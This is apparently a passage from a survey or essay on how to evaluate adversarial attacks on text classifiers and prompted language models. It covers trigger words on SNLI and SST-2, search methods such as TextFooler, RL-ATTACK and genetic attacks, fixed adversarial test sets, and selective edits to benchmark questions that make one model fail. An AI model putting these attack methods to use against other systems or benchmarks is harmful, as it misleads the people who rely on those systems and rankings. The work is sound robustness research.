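Column totals are misleading for the same reason. With chosen words, ELECTRA labelled about 66% of the pairs contradictions, up from 33%. That total partly reflects how the researchers assigned the words, because they mostly gave contradiction words to the entailed and neutral pairs but not to the contradictions. The increase does not by itself show that the triggers generally push ELECTRA towards that label.

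Choosing trigger words by true label can also make a defence look better than it is. Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA for one more pass on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers. Accuracy with triggers then rose to 90.1% on entailment, 87.5% on neutral and 92.0% on contradiction, all slightly higher than the same model's accuracy on unaltered pairs. The differences are small enough to be chance. But if the triggers in the added training examples were also chosen by label, the model could have learned that "nobody" at the front means entailment, which would raise its score on this test. Testing "nobody" on contradictions after the extra training would show whether it did.

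### A case study in single-class scoring

Arockiaraj and colleagues evaluate their triggers only on inputs of the class they want to flip. Their definition of accuracy is

accuracy = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP is the number of those inputs that the model still labels correctly and FN the number it gets wrong. This is class accuracy. The formula has no place for inputs of any other class, so a model that always gives the right answer for that one class scores 100%.

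The search was designed to find triggers that read like English. It kept only candidate words that fit common part-of-speech patterns and used GPT-2 to penalise unlikely phrases. The best triggers, one of which is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", reduced accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones.

That phrase is fluent, but it also expresses an opinion, so some of the "errors" it causes may be correct answers. Even the crude trigger "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 37.8%. The same researchers list reviews that the model still classified as positive despite the "garbage" trigger, such as "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heartwarming". They suspect that the model gives more weight to what follows "but" or "still". If so, it treats the insult as the first half of a mixed review, which suggests that it still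 distinguishes good from bad. They don't say how common this sentence structure is among the reviews that flipped to negative, so the examples are only weak evidence.

The evaluation of their defence has the same gap. They repeatedly generated triggers that make the model classify negative reviews as positive, and retrained it on texts containing those triggers. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on what they call the original development set rose from 82.5% to 83.9%. These percentages match whole numbers of reviews out of the 428 negative ones (13, 209, 353 and 359), and the accuracies on unaltered text do not match any whole number out of all 872 reviews. Apparently both measurements used only negative reviews, so a model that always answered "negative" would have scored 100% on both.

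The SNLI results in the same paper show what a fuller table might reveal. Arockiaraj and colleagues organise them by the label they started from and the label they wanted, but several words occur more than once. Collecting the figures for each word gives a partial view of its effect:

| Word added | Entailment (91.0% before) | Neutral (88.1% before) | Contradiction (79.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
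| mars | 0.1% | 1.4% | not reported |
| no | 0.2% | 3.5% | not reported |
| except | 5.1% | 41.2% | not reported |
| joyously | under 0.1% | not reported | 59.5% |
| spaghetti | 19.6% | not reported | 89.7% |
| because | not reported | 95.7% | 69.6% |

"Spaghetti" was a guess at a word that would make the model label contradictions as neutral. Instead, it raised accuracy on contradictions by ten points and lowered it on entailment by 71. "Because" raised accuracy on neutral pairs by nearly eight points and lowered it on contradictions by ten. Each word seems to push predictions towards one label, which helps the class with that label and harms the others. The gain from "spaghetti" therefore doesn't suggest that the model got better at recognising contradiction.

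Arockiaraj and colleagues list "mars" both as a word that turns entailment into contradiction and as one that turns neutral into entailment. For both to be true, the model would have to answer "entailment" when "mars" precedes a neutral hypothesis but almost never when it precedes an entailed one. It is much more likely that "mars" shifts the model's predictions towards contradiction for both kinds of pair. Class accuracy can't settle this because it counts wrong answers without recording which wrong label the model predicted.

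They also chose their "random" words by sampling from the vocabulary and keeping those with the most effect on the model's loss. That explains why their random word "sisters" left only 0.6% of entailed pairs correct when Verma and Agarwal's unselected words left ELECTRA with 71.2%, although the victim models may also differ in how easily a stray word misleads them.

### When one direction is all that matters

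There is a good argument for single-class figures, at least in security. A spammer wants the filter to let spam through and has no interest in making it block legitimate mail, so the only relevant number is the share of spam that a trigger moves to "not spam". It doesn't matter to the spammer whether the filter can no longer tell spam from legitimate mail or has only shifted its threshold, because the message arrives either way.

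Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, turn this argument into a formal problem. They call the class that attackers want to escape the sensitive class and list other examples, including malware, hate speech and fraudulent insurance claims. A classifier is robust at an input *x* of that class, up to a distance *r*, if

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) = sensitive class, for every change δ smaller than *r*

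They do not require the same guarantee for the other class. The targeted success rate is therefore the right measure in their setting, since accuracy on legitimate mail containing a spammer's trigger would measure a case that hardly ever occurs.

Accuracy on the other class still matters. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a classifier that always predicts the sensitive class is perfectly robust by this definition but useless, because it gets every input of the other class wrong. Moving the threshold trades robustness on one class for accuracy on the other, so they set each classifier's threshold to make its accuracy on unaltered inputs the same for both classes before comparing robustness. A single-class defence result, such as the one on negative reviews above, needs at least this precaution.

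Whether the other classes matter depends on the claim. If a company wants a model to label negative reviews of its products as positive, the accuracy drop on negative reviews measures its chances of success. It is hard to think of anyone who profits from making a model label entailments as contradictions. Researchers mostly use SNLI triggers as evidence of what a model has learned, and for that they need results on the other classes too.

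### Which classes are easy to leave, and which to reach

Even for an attacker with one goal, the targeted success rate depends on both the original label and the target label. Wang and colleagues measured it for every such pair on Chinese news headlines in 14 categories. "Constellation news" (horoscopes) was the easiest original label to change, and sports news was the hardest. Technology and entertainment were the easiest target labels to produce, and lottery news was the hardest.

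The attack's success rate depended on the target category. The standard target was technology news, chosen because it gave the highest success rate. With no limits on replacement characters, the attack succeeded on 94.5% of headlines. When the target was instead the next category in numerical order after each headline's own, success fell to 90.3%, and the attack had to change an average of 4.5 characters instead of 3.0. A success rate for the easiest target is valid, but it shouldn't be used to represent targeted attacks in general.

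Accuracy can also differ widely between classes in image classifiers. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) studied models trained on adversarial examples as a defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such model had 52.1% accuracy overall under a standard attack that adjusts the pixels, but 71.6% on cars and 25.3% on cats.

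Stronger attacks reduced accuracy most on classes that were already weak. When Tian and colleagues improved the attack on another defended model, overall accuracy fell ten points, from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell 25 points on deer and 17 on cats, but less than four on horses, so calling the improved attack "ten points stronger" would be accurate for few of these classes.

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so the amount of training data can't explain why models are less robust on some classes than others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found much the same strong and weak classes across many network designs and training settings, and attributed them to the dataset. Training on adversarial examples usually widened the gaps between classes. They warn that average robustness can give false confidence if the weak class is important, such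 as people in the path of a self-driving car.

Tian and colleagues also recorded which classes the models confused in image attacks. The confusions were roughly symmetrical. Models mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, but seldom mistook an animal for a vehicle. We'd expect this pattern if the attack destroyed a fine distinction. SNLI triggers readily make models label entailed pairs as contradictions but rarely make them label contradictions as entailments, which looks more like a push in one direction. The comparison is limited because the image attacks changed each picture separately, while a trigger makes the same change to every text.

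### What to report for each trigger

A researcher can remove most of this uncertainty by adding the existing trigger to examples from the classes it wasn't meant for and running the model on them.

- Add each trigger to inputs of every class, and publish the predictions before and after in a table with true classes as rows and predicted labels as columns. On SNLI this means nine percentages before the attack and nine after it for each word.
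- Run the same test with random words of the same number and in the same position. Report the average over many unselected words, which shows what any insertion would do, as well as the most damaging random sequence, as Song and colleagues did.
- Report balanced accuracy, the plain average of the class accuracies, for one trigger at a time. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on SST-2 and 33.3% on SNLI. A result far below that means the trigger has done more than push predictions towards one label.
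- On SST-2, add d′ or the share of positive–negative pairs that the model still ranks correctly, because a pure change of threshold also lowers balanced accuracy.
- If the claim concerns an attacker with a single aim, lead with the targeted success rate, and give clean accuracy on both classes beside it.

For "zoning tapping fiennes", the published results fill only part of such a table:

| True class | Called positive, before | Called negative, before | Called positive, with trigger | Called negative, with trigger | With random words |
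|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 86.2% | 13.8% | 29.1% | 70.9% | not reported |
| Negative | 13.4% | 86.6% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Completing the trigger columns would take one run of the model over the roughly 900 negative reviews in the test set.

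## Comparing models and attacks fairly

A researcher comparing the strength of two attacks has to run both against the same trained model. Comparing the robustness of two models requires running the same attack, with the same settings, against each. Any other difference between the two tests could explain the result.

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Victim model | Two BERT classifiers trained on SNLI can differ in accuracy and in the words they rely on |
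| Test inputs | One sample may contain more short or ambiguous sentences |
| Constraints | Looser rules let more altered texts count as successes |
| Query limit | A slow search may look weak because it had to stop early |
| Feedback | An attacker who sees probabilities needs far fewer queries than one who sees only labels |

The attack success rate can also mislead when comparing models, because it leaves out inputs that a model got wrong before the attack. Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack changes 45 of those predictions, while model B classifies 70 correctly and the attack changes 28. The success rate is 50% against A and only 40% against B, even though A still classifies more inputs correctly after the attack (45, compared with 42 for B). B's rate is probably lower because it excludes the hardest inputs, which B had already misclassified. Comparing the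 models only on inputs that both classified correctly before the attack avoids this problem.

### Two searches under the same constraints

Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for the genetic attack. TextFooler's greedy search may have been better, but its constraints were also looser. It accepted a replacement word at a similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack used a threshold of 0.75.

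Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both searches under the same constraints, against BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They ran both once with TextFooler's constraints and once with the tightened ones they had set using readers' ratings.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
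| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Tightened | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Tightened | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's search when both used the same constraints, which reverses the published ranking. TextFooler had appeared stronger because its constraints were looser. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, while changing the search method moved it by at most four.

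The genetic search succeeded more often, but it used 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under the tightened ones. It starts with 60 versions of each text, so a limit of 77 queries would stop it soon after the first generation. It is the better search when an attacker can make thousands of queries per text, and probably the worse one otherwise.

The 1.4-point lead under the tightened constraints is also small enough to be chance. The 3.9-point lead under TextFooler's constraints is harder to attribute to chance, but Morris and colleagues also report a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler with its original settings on the same dataset. Two runs of nominally the same attack therefore differ by more than the two searches do. Researchers should compare a new search with a rerun of the old one, because a published figure may come from a slightly different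 setup.

### Reading the RL-ATTACK results

TextFooler and BERT-Attack draw on the same replacement words whichever model they attack. RL-ATTACK, by Chen and colleagues, learns which replacements work against a particular victim. The attacker is a copy of BERT that proposes a word for any position in a text, and its training on SNLI works as follows:

1. Take a premise and hypothesis from the training data, pick some positions at random and let the attacker fill them with new words.
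2. Ask the victim for the probability of the true label before and after the change. The drop in that probability is the reward.
3. Adjust the attacker so that replacements with a high reward become more likely.

The adjustment follows the direction

(1/*b*) × Σ *rᵢ* ∇ log *A*(*xᵢ′* | *xᵢ*)

where *b* is the number of texts in a batch, *rᵢ* is the reward for the *i*-th text, and *A*(*xᵢ′* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the attacker turns *xᵢ* into *xᵢ′*. A replacement that cuts the victim's confidence from 92% to 40% earns 0.52 and becomes more likely, while one that raises the confidence earns a negative reward and becomes less likely. The gradient here belongs to the attacker, so the method needs only the victim's probabilities.

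After training, the attack works much like TextFooler. It ranks the words of the hypothesis by how much the victim model depends on them, tries up to 40 candidates at each of the three most important positions, and keeps the most damaging.

| Attack on BERT, SNLI | Feedback | Accuracy under attack | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | Probabilities | 2.03% | 13 | 0.65 |
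| RL-ATTACK without training | Probabilities | 5.73% | 18 | 0.60 |
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 4.00% | 60 | 0.45 |
| BERT-Attack | Probabilities | 5.73% | 16 | 0.40 |
| SSPAttack | Labels only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.54 |
| HQA-Attack | Labels only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.54 |
| TextHoaxer | Labels only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.39 |
| LeapAttack | Labels only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.35 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in whether the attacker was trained. Training the attacker lowered BERT's accuracy by a further 3.7 points on SNLI, several times the standard error of 0.54, and by one to two points on the two MultiNLI test sets. But even the untrained attacker removed nearly all of BERT's accuracy, so most of the attack's strength must come from its search and from permissive rules.

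Those rules are very permissive. The method can reward similarity to the original text as well as damage, but Chen and colleagues set the weight of similarity to zero for the natural language inference experiments. They also didn't impose a grammar constraint, so the attack could change "people." to "peopleg".

The average of 13 queries per text excludes the queries that the attacker made during training, which went to the same BERT classifier it later attacked. If training took 100,000 queries and the attacker then attacked 1,000 texts, the average including training would be 113 queries per text. Chen and colleagues reply that they train against cheap, offline models. That reply is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but not for a paid service that counts requests.

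The other rows seem to come from different experiments. TextFooler's accuracy, query count, similarity and share of changed words all match figures published in 2020, so the row was probably copied rather than rerun on the same victim model. The BERT-Attack row also matches the 2020 results except for its accuracy, which was 7.4% then. The new figure of 5.73% is the same as the untrained attacker's, so it may be a copying error.

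Accuracy no longer separates the four label-only attacks. All four leave accuracy at 1.30%, only a little more than one standard error below RL-ATTACK's 2.03%, and they also tie on both MultiNLI test sets, at 2.9% and 1.7%. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these rows directly, because the feedback and the query limits differ. A lower query limit would leave more room for the attacks to differ, and a curve of accuracy against similarity would show which attack lowers accuracy most for the same amount of change to the text.

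### Fresh attacks and fixed test sets

Attacking every model from scratch takes time, so researchers often evaluate models on a fixed set of adversarial texts. Every model is then tested on the same inputs, and human readers need to check the labels only once. But an attacker picked these texts because they fooled one particular model, and other models may have different weaknesses.

Tests of BERT-Attack on MultiNLI in 2020 illustrate how misleading this can be:

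| Model | Before the attack | On texts made against BERT-base | Under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.2% | 59% | 9.6% |
| BERT-large | 86.4% | 43% | 13.2% |

ESIM looks far more robust than BERT-large on the fixed texts, but does slightly worse under a fresh attack. BERT-large resembles BERT-base, so the changes that fool BERT-base also fool it, while ESIM has other weaknesses that these texts don't test. A set made against one model therefore overstates the robustness of models unlike it.

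Someone could exploit this. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried to alter exam questions so that one language model would fail while its competitors still succeeded. They used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Standard attacks rarely lowered the target's accuracy by over five points more than they lowered the others'. They then added a constraint that accepts an altered question only if the target gets it wrong and the other models get it right. They found that such selective attacks exist and can change the models' ranking.

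The best-known fixed sets for sentiment and inference differ in how much they depend on a particular model:

| Set | Where the texts come from | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE (2021) | Automatic attacks on GLUE texts, including SST-2 and MultiNLI, with human checks | The attacked models and the checkers |
| AdvGLUE++ (2023) | Further attacks on GLUE texts, among them TextBugger, TextFooler and the particle swarm | The attacked models |
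| Adversarial NLI (2020) | People write pairs to fool a model, in three rounds of rising difficulty | The models used in each round, and the writers |
| Challenge sets | Templates or fixed edits that test a suspected weakness | The designers' ideas about what models get wrong |

Automatic attacks raise doubts about whether the labels are still correct. Asante and colleagues say the changes in AdvGLUE++ largely preserve meaning. But Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) say in *aiXamine*, a test suite for language models, that the changes in both sets alter "semantic intent". If they are right, some of the original labels no longer apply.

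In Adversarial NLI, people wrote new pairs instead of altering old ones, so a model can't succeed by recognising the original. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) describes Adversarial NLI's premises as longer than SNLI's, with several sentences from varied subjects. A lower score may therefore reflect the difficulty of longer texts as well as the writers' tricks.

*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) shows that testing only on SNLI can make a method's loss of accuracy look much smaller than it is on harder data. Replacing the sentences with graphs of simple statements lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI, but by 9 to 14 points on Adversarial NLI. Adding 600,000 training pairs from other datasets recovered only 0.6 points on Adversarial NLI.

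#### Results on challenge sets

Chien and Kalita tested models on three challenge sets. One, by Glockner and colleagues, changes a single word in an SNLI pair using relations from WordNet. Another, by Naik and colleagues, is based on 100 mistakes by the best model of the time. It adds misspellings, antonyms and irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true".

McCoy and colleagues built the third set from templates to test whether models answer "entailment" just because the two sentences share their words. For example, "The managers were advised by the athlete" doesn't entail "The managers advised the athlete". The last two rows below give this set's two classes separately.

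| Test | ESIM | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, unaltered | 76.8% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| One word replaced | 65.6% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Misspellings, antonyms and added phrases | 68.4% | 74.3% | 77.2% |
| Shared words, entailed | 96.5% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| Shared words, not entailed | 1.6% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

The two versions of BERT are less than two points apart on MultiNLI but 29 points apart on the last row. Part of that gap comes from BERT-large answering "not entailed" more often, which also makes it seven points worse on entailed pairs. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy is 75.9% for the smaller version and 87.0% for BERT-large, so the real improvement is nearer 11 points. ESIM's average is 49%, no better than guessing between the two answers.

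ESIM's 65.6% comes from the paper that introduced the one-word test, whereas Chien and Kalita ran the BERT models themselves, so ESIM may have been trained on different data. The other rows don't have this problem.

A failure on a challenge set can come from the model or from its training data. Chien and Kalita describe a check, devised by other researchers, that trains the model on a few challenge examples and then retests it on both the challenge set and ordinary data. If the model now passes the challenge set and keeps its old accuracy on ordinary data, its original training data lacked such cases. If it still fails the challenge set, the fault probably lies in its design or training process. If it improves on the challenge set but gets worse on ordinary data, the challenge examples may have artifacts of their own.

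Challenge sets are better for comparing models than recycled adversarial texts, because their designers didn't choose individual texts based on the errors of any model being compared. But they can't replace a fresh attack, because an attacker can exploit weaknesses the designers didn't think of.

### How large language models do

*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that models trained for the task still outperformed prompted language models on unaltered SNLI pairs in late 2025. Among the trained models, DeBERTa scored about 90% and a version of RoBERTa scored up to 92.8%. Both are successors of BERT.

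*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) summarises an earlier study that found a larger gap on MultiNLI. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored about 67% when asked to choose a lettered answer, while a trained DeBERTa reached 91.1%. The two language models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of 2026 would perform.

The trained models have also seen hundreds of thousands of examples of how crowd workers use "neutral" and "contradiction", including the artifacts, which gives them an advantage unrelated to reasoning. A prompted model has only a sentence or two of instructions. If it applies a stricter idea of entailment than the workers did, it will lose points on pairs where its answer is defensible.

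Deniz and colleagues tested 121 language models on the altered texts in AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. They ran each prompt once at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely output, and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per answer. They call GPT-5 mini "GPT-5" and Claude Haiku 4.5 "Claude-4.5", which can mislead, so the table uses the full names. It gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | SST-2, AdvGLUE | SST-2, AdvGLUE++ | MultiNLI, AdvGLUE | MultiNLI, AdvGLUE++ |
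|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 85.1 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.1 | 82.7 | 79.3 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1 | 83.0 | 61.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.3 | 82.1 | 73.6 | 47.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.6 | 73.8 | 53.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 35.8 |

The percentages in the AdvGLUE columns match whole-number counts out of 148 sentences for SST-2 and 121 pairs for MultiNLI. With so few items, each score has a margin of error of about six to nine points either way. Gemini's lead over Gemma on SST-2 is nine sentences.

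Deniz and colleagues call AdvGLUE the "clean" condition, but both sets contain altered texts. Without each model's accuracy on the original texts, readers cannot calculate how much the changes lowered it. GPT-4o's 66.2% accuracy might reflect errors caused by the changes, or its answers might differ from many SST-2 labels even on the original sentences, perhaps because those sentences are only faintly positive or negative.

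All six models score higher on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE for sentiment, but lower for inference. Claude Haiku 4.5's 27.6% on AdvGLUE++ inference is below the 33% that guessing would give if the three classes were equally common. The adversarial changes may have consistently led it to wrong answers. They may also have changed the correct labels, which happens easily in inference, so that right answers are marked wrong. Having readers relabel a few hundred of these pairs would show how much of the low score is due to incorrect labels.

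These scores probably overstate how well the models would resist an attacker. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ predate all six models, so none of their texts was chosen to exploit these models' particular weaknesses.

### When the victim is a prompted model

Unlike a trained classifier, which maps a text directly to a label, a prompted language model needs an instruction and a method for converting its reply into a label. Both are part of the system under attack, so changing either can change the result.

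#### Instruction wording

Dikaios and colleagues put a single worked example in the prompt and varied its label. Even without an attack, this changed accuracy significantly for most of their five models, and an example of entailment worked best. A comparison that uses one prompt for every model may therefore favour whichever model the prompt suits. Testing several prompts, chosen before the attack, shows how much of a difference between models depends on the prompt.

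Task training can matter even more. It nearly halved the success rate of Liang and colleagues' attack on Qwen2.5, so a fair comparison requires knowing whether the model was only prompted or was trained on the task.

#### Answers that fit no label

A language model can refuse, hedge or reach its output limit before it answers. Dubrovsky and colleagues allowed their models one token of output, took the first valid letter and counted a reply with no valid letter as wrong. Under such a rule, an edit that makes the model begin with "Well" counts as a successful attack, even if the model would then have given the right answer.

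This may explain a result from Deniz and colleagues, who compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version retrained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The average score on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ was 56.9 for the original model and 2.6 for the retrained one. They interpret the drop as a collapse of robustness caused by the way the model was retrained.

Four of the five tasks in each set have two possible answers, and MultiNLI has three, so guessing would score about 47. A model that gave valid answers but was easily misled would be unlikely to score 2.6. A simpler explanation for that score is that the model seldom answered in the expected form, for instance because it was still reasoning when it reached the token limit.

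Deniz and colleagues also compared the two models' internal representations on 50 altered SST-2 texts and found them almost unrelated. This result is inconclusive because retraining may have changed the representations of unaltered texts just as much. Reporting invalid answers separately, before and after the attack, would distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Missing probabilities

TextFooler and RL-ATTACK rank words by how much the probability of the true label falls. A service that returns only text doesn't provide this probability, so the attacker must use a label-only method or make repeated queries to estimate it.

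Researchers who run a model on their own computers can calculate it. Dubrovsky and colleagues take the model's raw scores for the permitted answers and convert them into probabilities:

*p*(*y*) = exp(*z_y*) / Σ exp(*z_k*)

where *z_y* is the score for answer *y* and the sum runs over all the permitted answers. Dikaios and colleagues also choose labels from such scores, which guarantees a valid label every time. But the chosen label may differ from what the model would write if it could reason first. An attack on these scores tests a different victim from the chatbot that people use.

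Some studies avoid the problem by altering texts without querying the victim model. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) used a BERT model to replace words in XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, and gave the results to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accuracy was similar across languages, partly because Gemini tended to default to "neutral", but the share of answers that stayed the same varied substantially. This is a much weaker test than TextFooler because it doesn't search for the words whose replacement would do the most harm, so a good score on it shouldn't be compared directly with a score under an attack that does.

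#### Test data seen in training

SST has been public since 2013 and SNLI since 2015, labels included, so a language model may have been trained on the test sentences. If it has memorized their labels, its clean accuracy will be too high. Changing a word may then make the text unfamiliar and lower accuracy, even if the change isn't misleading. A researcher would mistake this loss of memorized answers for a lack of robustness.

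Ordinary paraphrases can help show whether an attack's search for damaging words caused the drop in accuracy. The researcher rewords the texts without using the model's outputs and has readers confirm the labels. If accuracy falls almost as much as it did under attack, the search contributed little, and the likelier cause is memorization of the original texts or a general sensitivity to wording. Testing on newly written sentences would distinguish between these two causes. Models may also have memorized examples from AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI, which have been online for years too.

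### Starting from the model instead of the attack

Much of this literature aims to show that a new attack beats the old ones. Someone choosing a model has a different question, namely what kinds of input it will get wrong. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, propose organising tests around that question, and their software RobTest checks a model against eight kinds of change:

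- Characters: typing errors, look-alike characters and spellings that sound the same.
- Words: synonyms, words suggested by the context and changed endings such as "watched" for "watch".
- Sentences: different syntax and irrelevant additions such as "True is not False".

They also mark whether each change would mostly come from ordinary users, attackers or both. For example, ordinary users often make typing errors but would rarely add "True is not False" to a film review.

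RobTest reports two scores for each kind of change. The worst-case score counts an input as correct only if the model gets every altered version right, and the average score is the share of versions it gets right. If a model correctly classifies 99 of 100 versions of a sentence, its worst-case score on that sentence is 0% and its average score is 99%. The worst-case score is more relevant to a determined attacker, who needs only one success, and the average is more relevant to ordinary users who mistype at random. The worst-case score can only fall as the tester tries more versions, so it means little unless the number of versions is reported. Chen, Gao and colleagues generated at least 100 versions per text at each level of change in their experiments on SST-2 and two other datasets.

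Their way of handling validity is also different. Annotators had judged only 20% to 32% of the texts from three common attacks to be valid. One of the invalid SST-2 examples replaces "love" with "hate" in a positive review. But a fixed similarity threshold would also reject harmless misspellings, so they test the model at several levels of change and give lightly altered texts more weight, since those are more likely to be valid. With scores θ₁ to θₙ ordered from the heaviest changes to the lightest, they start with *V*₁ = θ₁ and calculate

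*V_t* = β *V*_(*t*−1) + (1 − β) θ_*t*

Suppose a model scores 30% under heavy changes, 60% under moderate ones and 80% under light ones. With β = 0.5, combining the heavy and moderate scores gives 45%, and combining that with the light score gives a final score of 62.5%. With β = 0.2 the final score is 74.8%, and with β = 0.8 it is 44.8%.

The paper recommends a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to emphasise heavily altered texts. But as this example shows, a smaller β gives more weight to the last level, where texts are altered least. Following the recommendation would therefore make a fragile model look safer. Publishing the score at each level avoids this problem and lets readers choose their own weights.

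### From test sets to deployed systems

Models that people download have the same kinds of weakness. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and chose 20 for testing. Six attacks on four datasets succeeded 52.7% of the time on average. That average depends on which attacks they selected and how strict each one was, so it isn't a real attacker's chance of success.

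Their results on related models are more useful for judging risk, because developers often take a published classifier and train it further for their own purpose. Further training raised the attack success rate by 12.6% on average for models based on BERT, while models based on ELECTRA tended to become more robust. Of the altered texts that fooled the original model, 71.3% also fooled the version trained from it. An attacker who can identify the public model behind a private service can therefore prepare most of the attack without querying the service, so query limits would give little protection against this.

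Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters switched on because users encounter the whole deployed system, not just its classifier. They also recorded each commercial model's exact identifier and the date of its last test, since providers can change a model without notice and a robustness figure may be out of date within weeks.

SST and SNLI results are useful evidence about such systems when they reveal a type of failure with a known cause. If a classifier has learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, models built from it may do the same, and a developer can test for this. The percentages don't apply to such systems, because customer reviews are usually longer than the snippets in SST and few companies need to compare captions of the same photograph. To estimate how often a particular service would fail, its developer has to attack it with texts from its own users,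 under the query limit it actually enforces, and have people check the labels.
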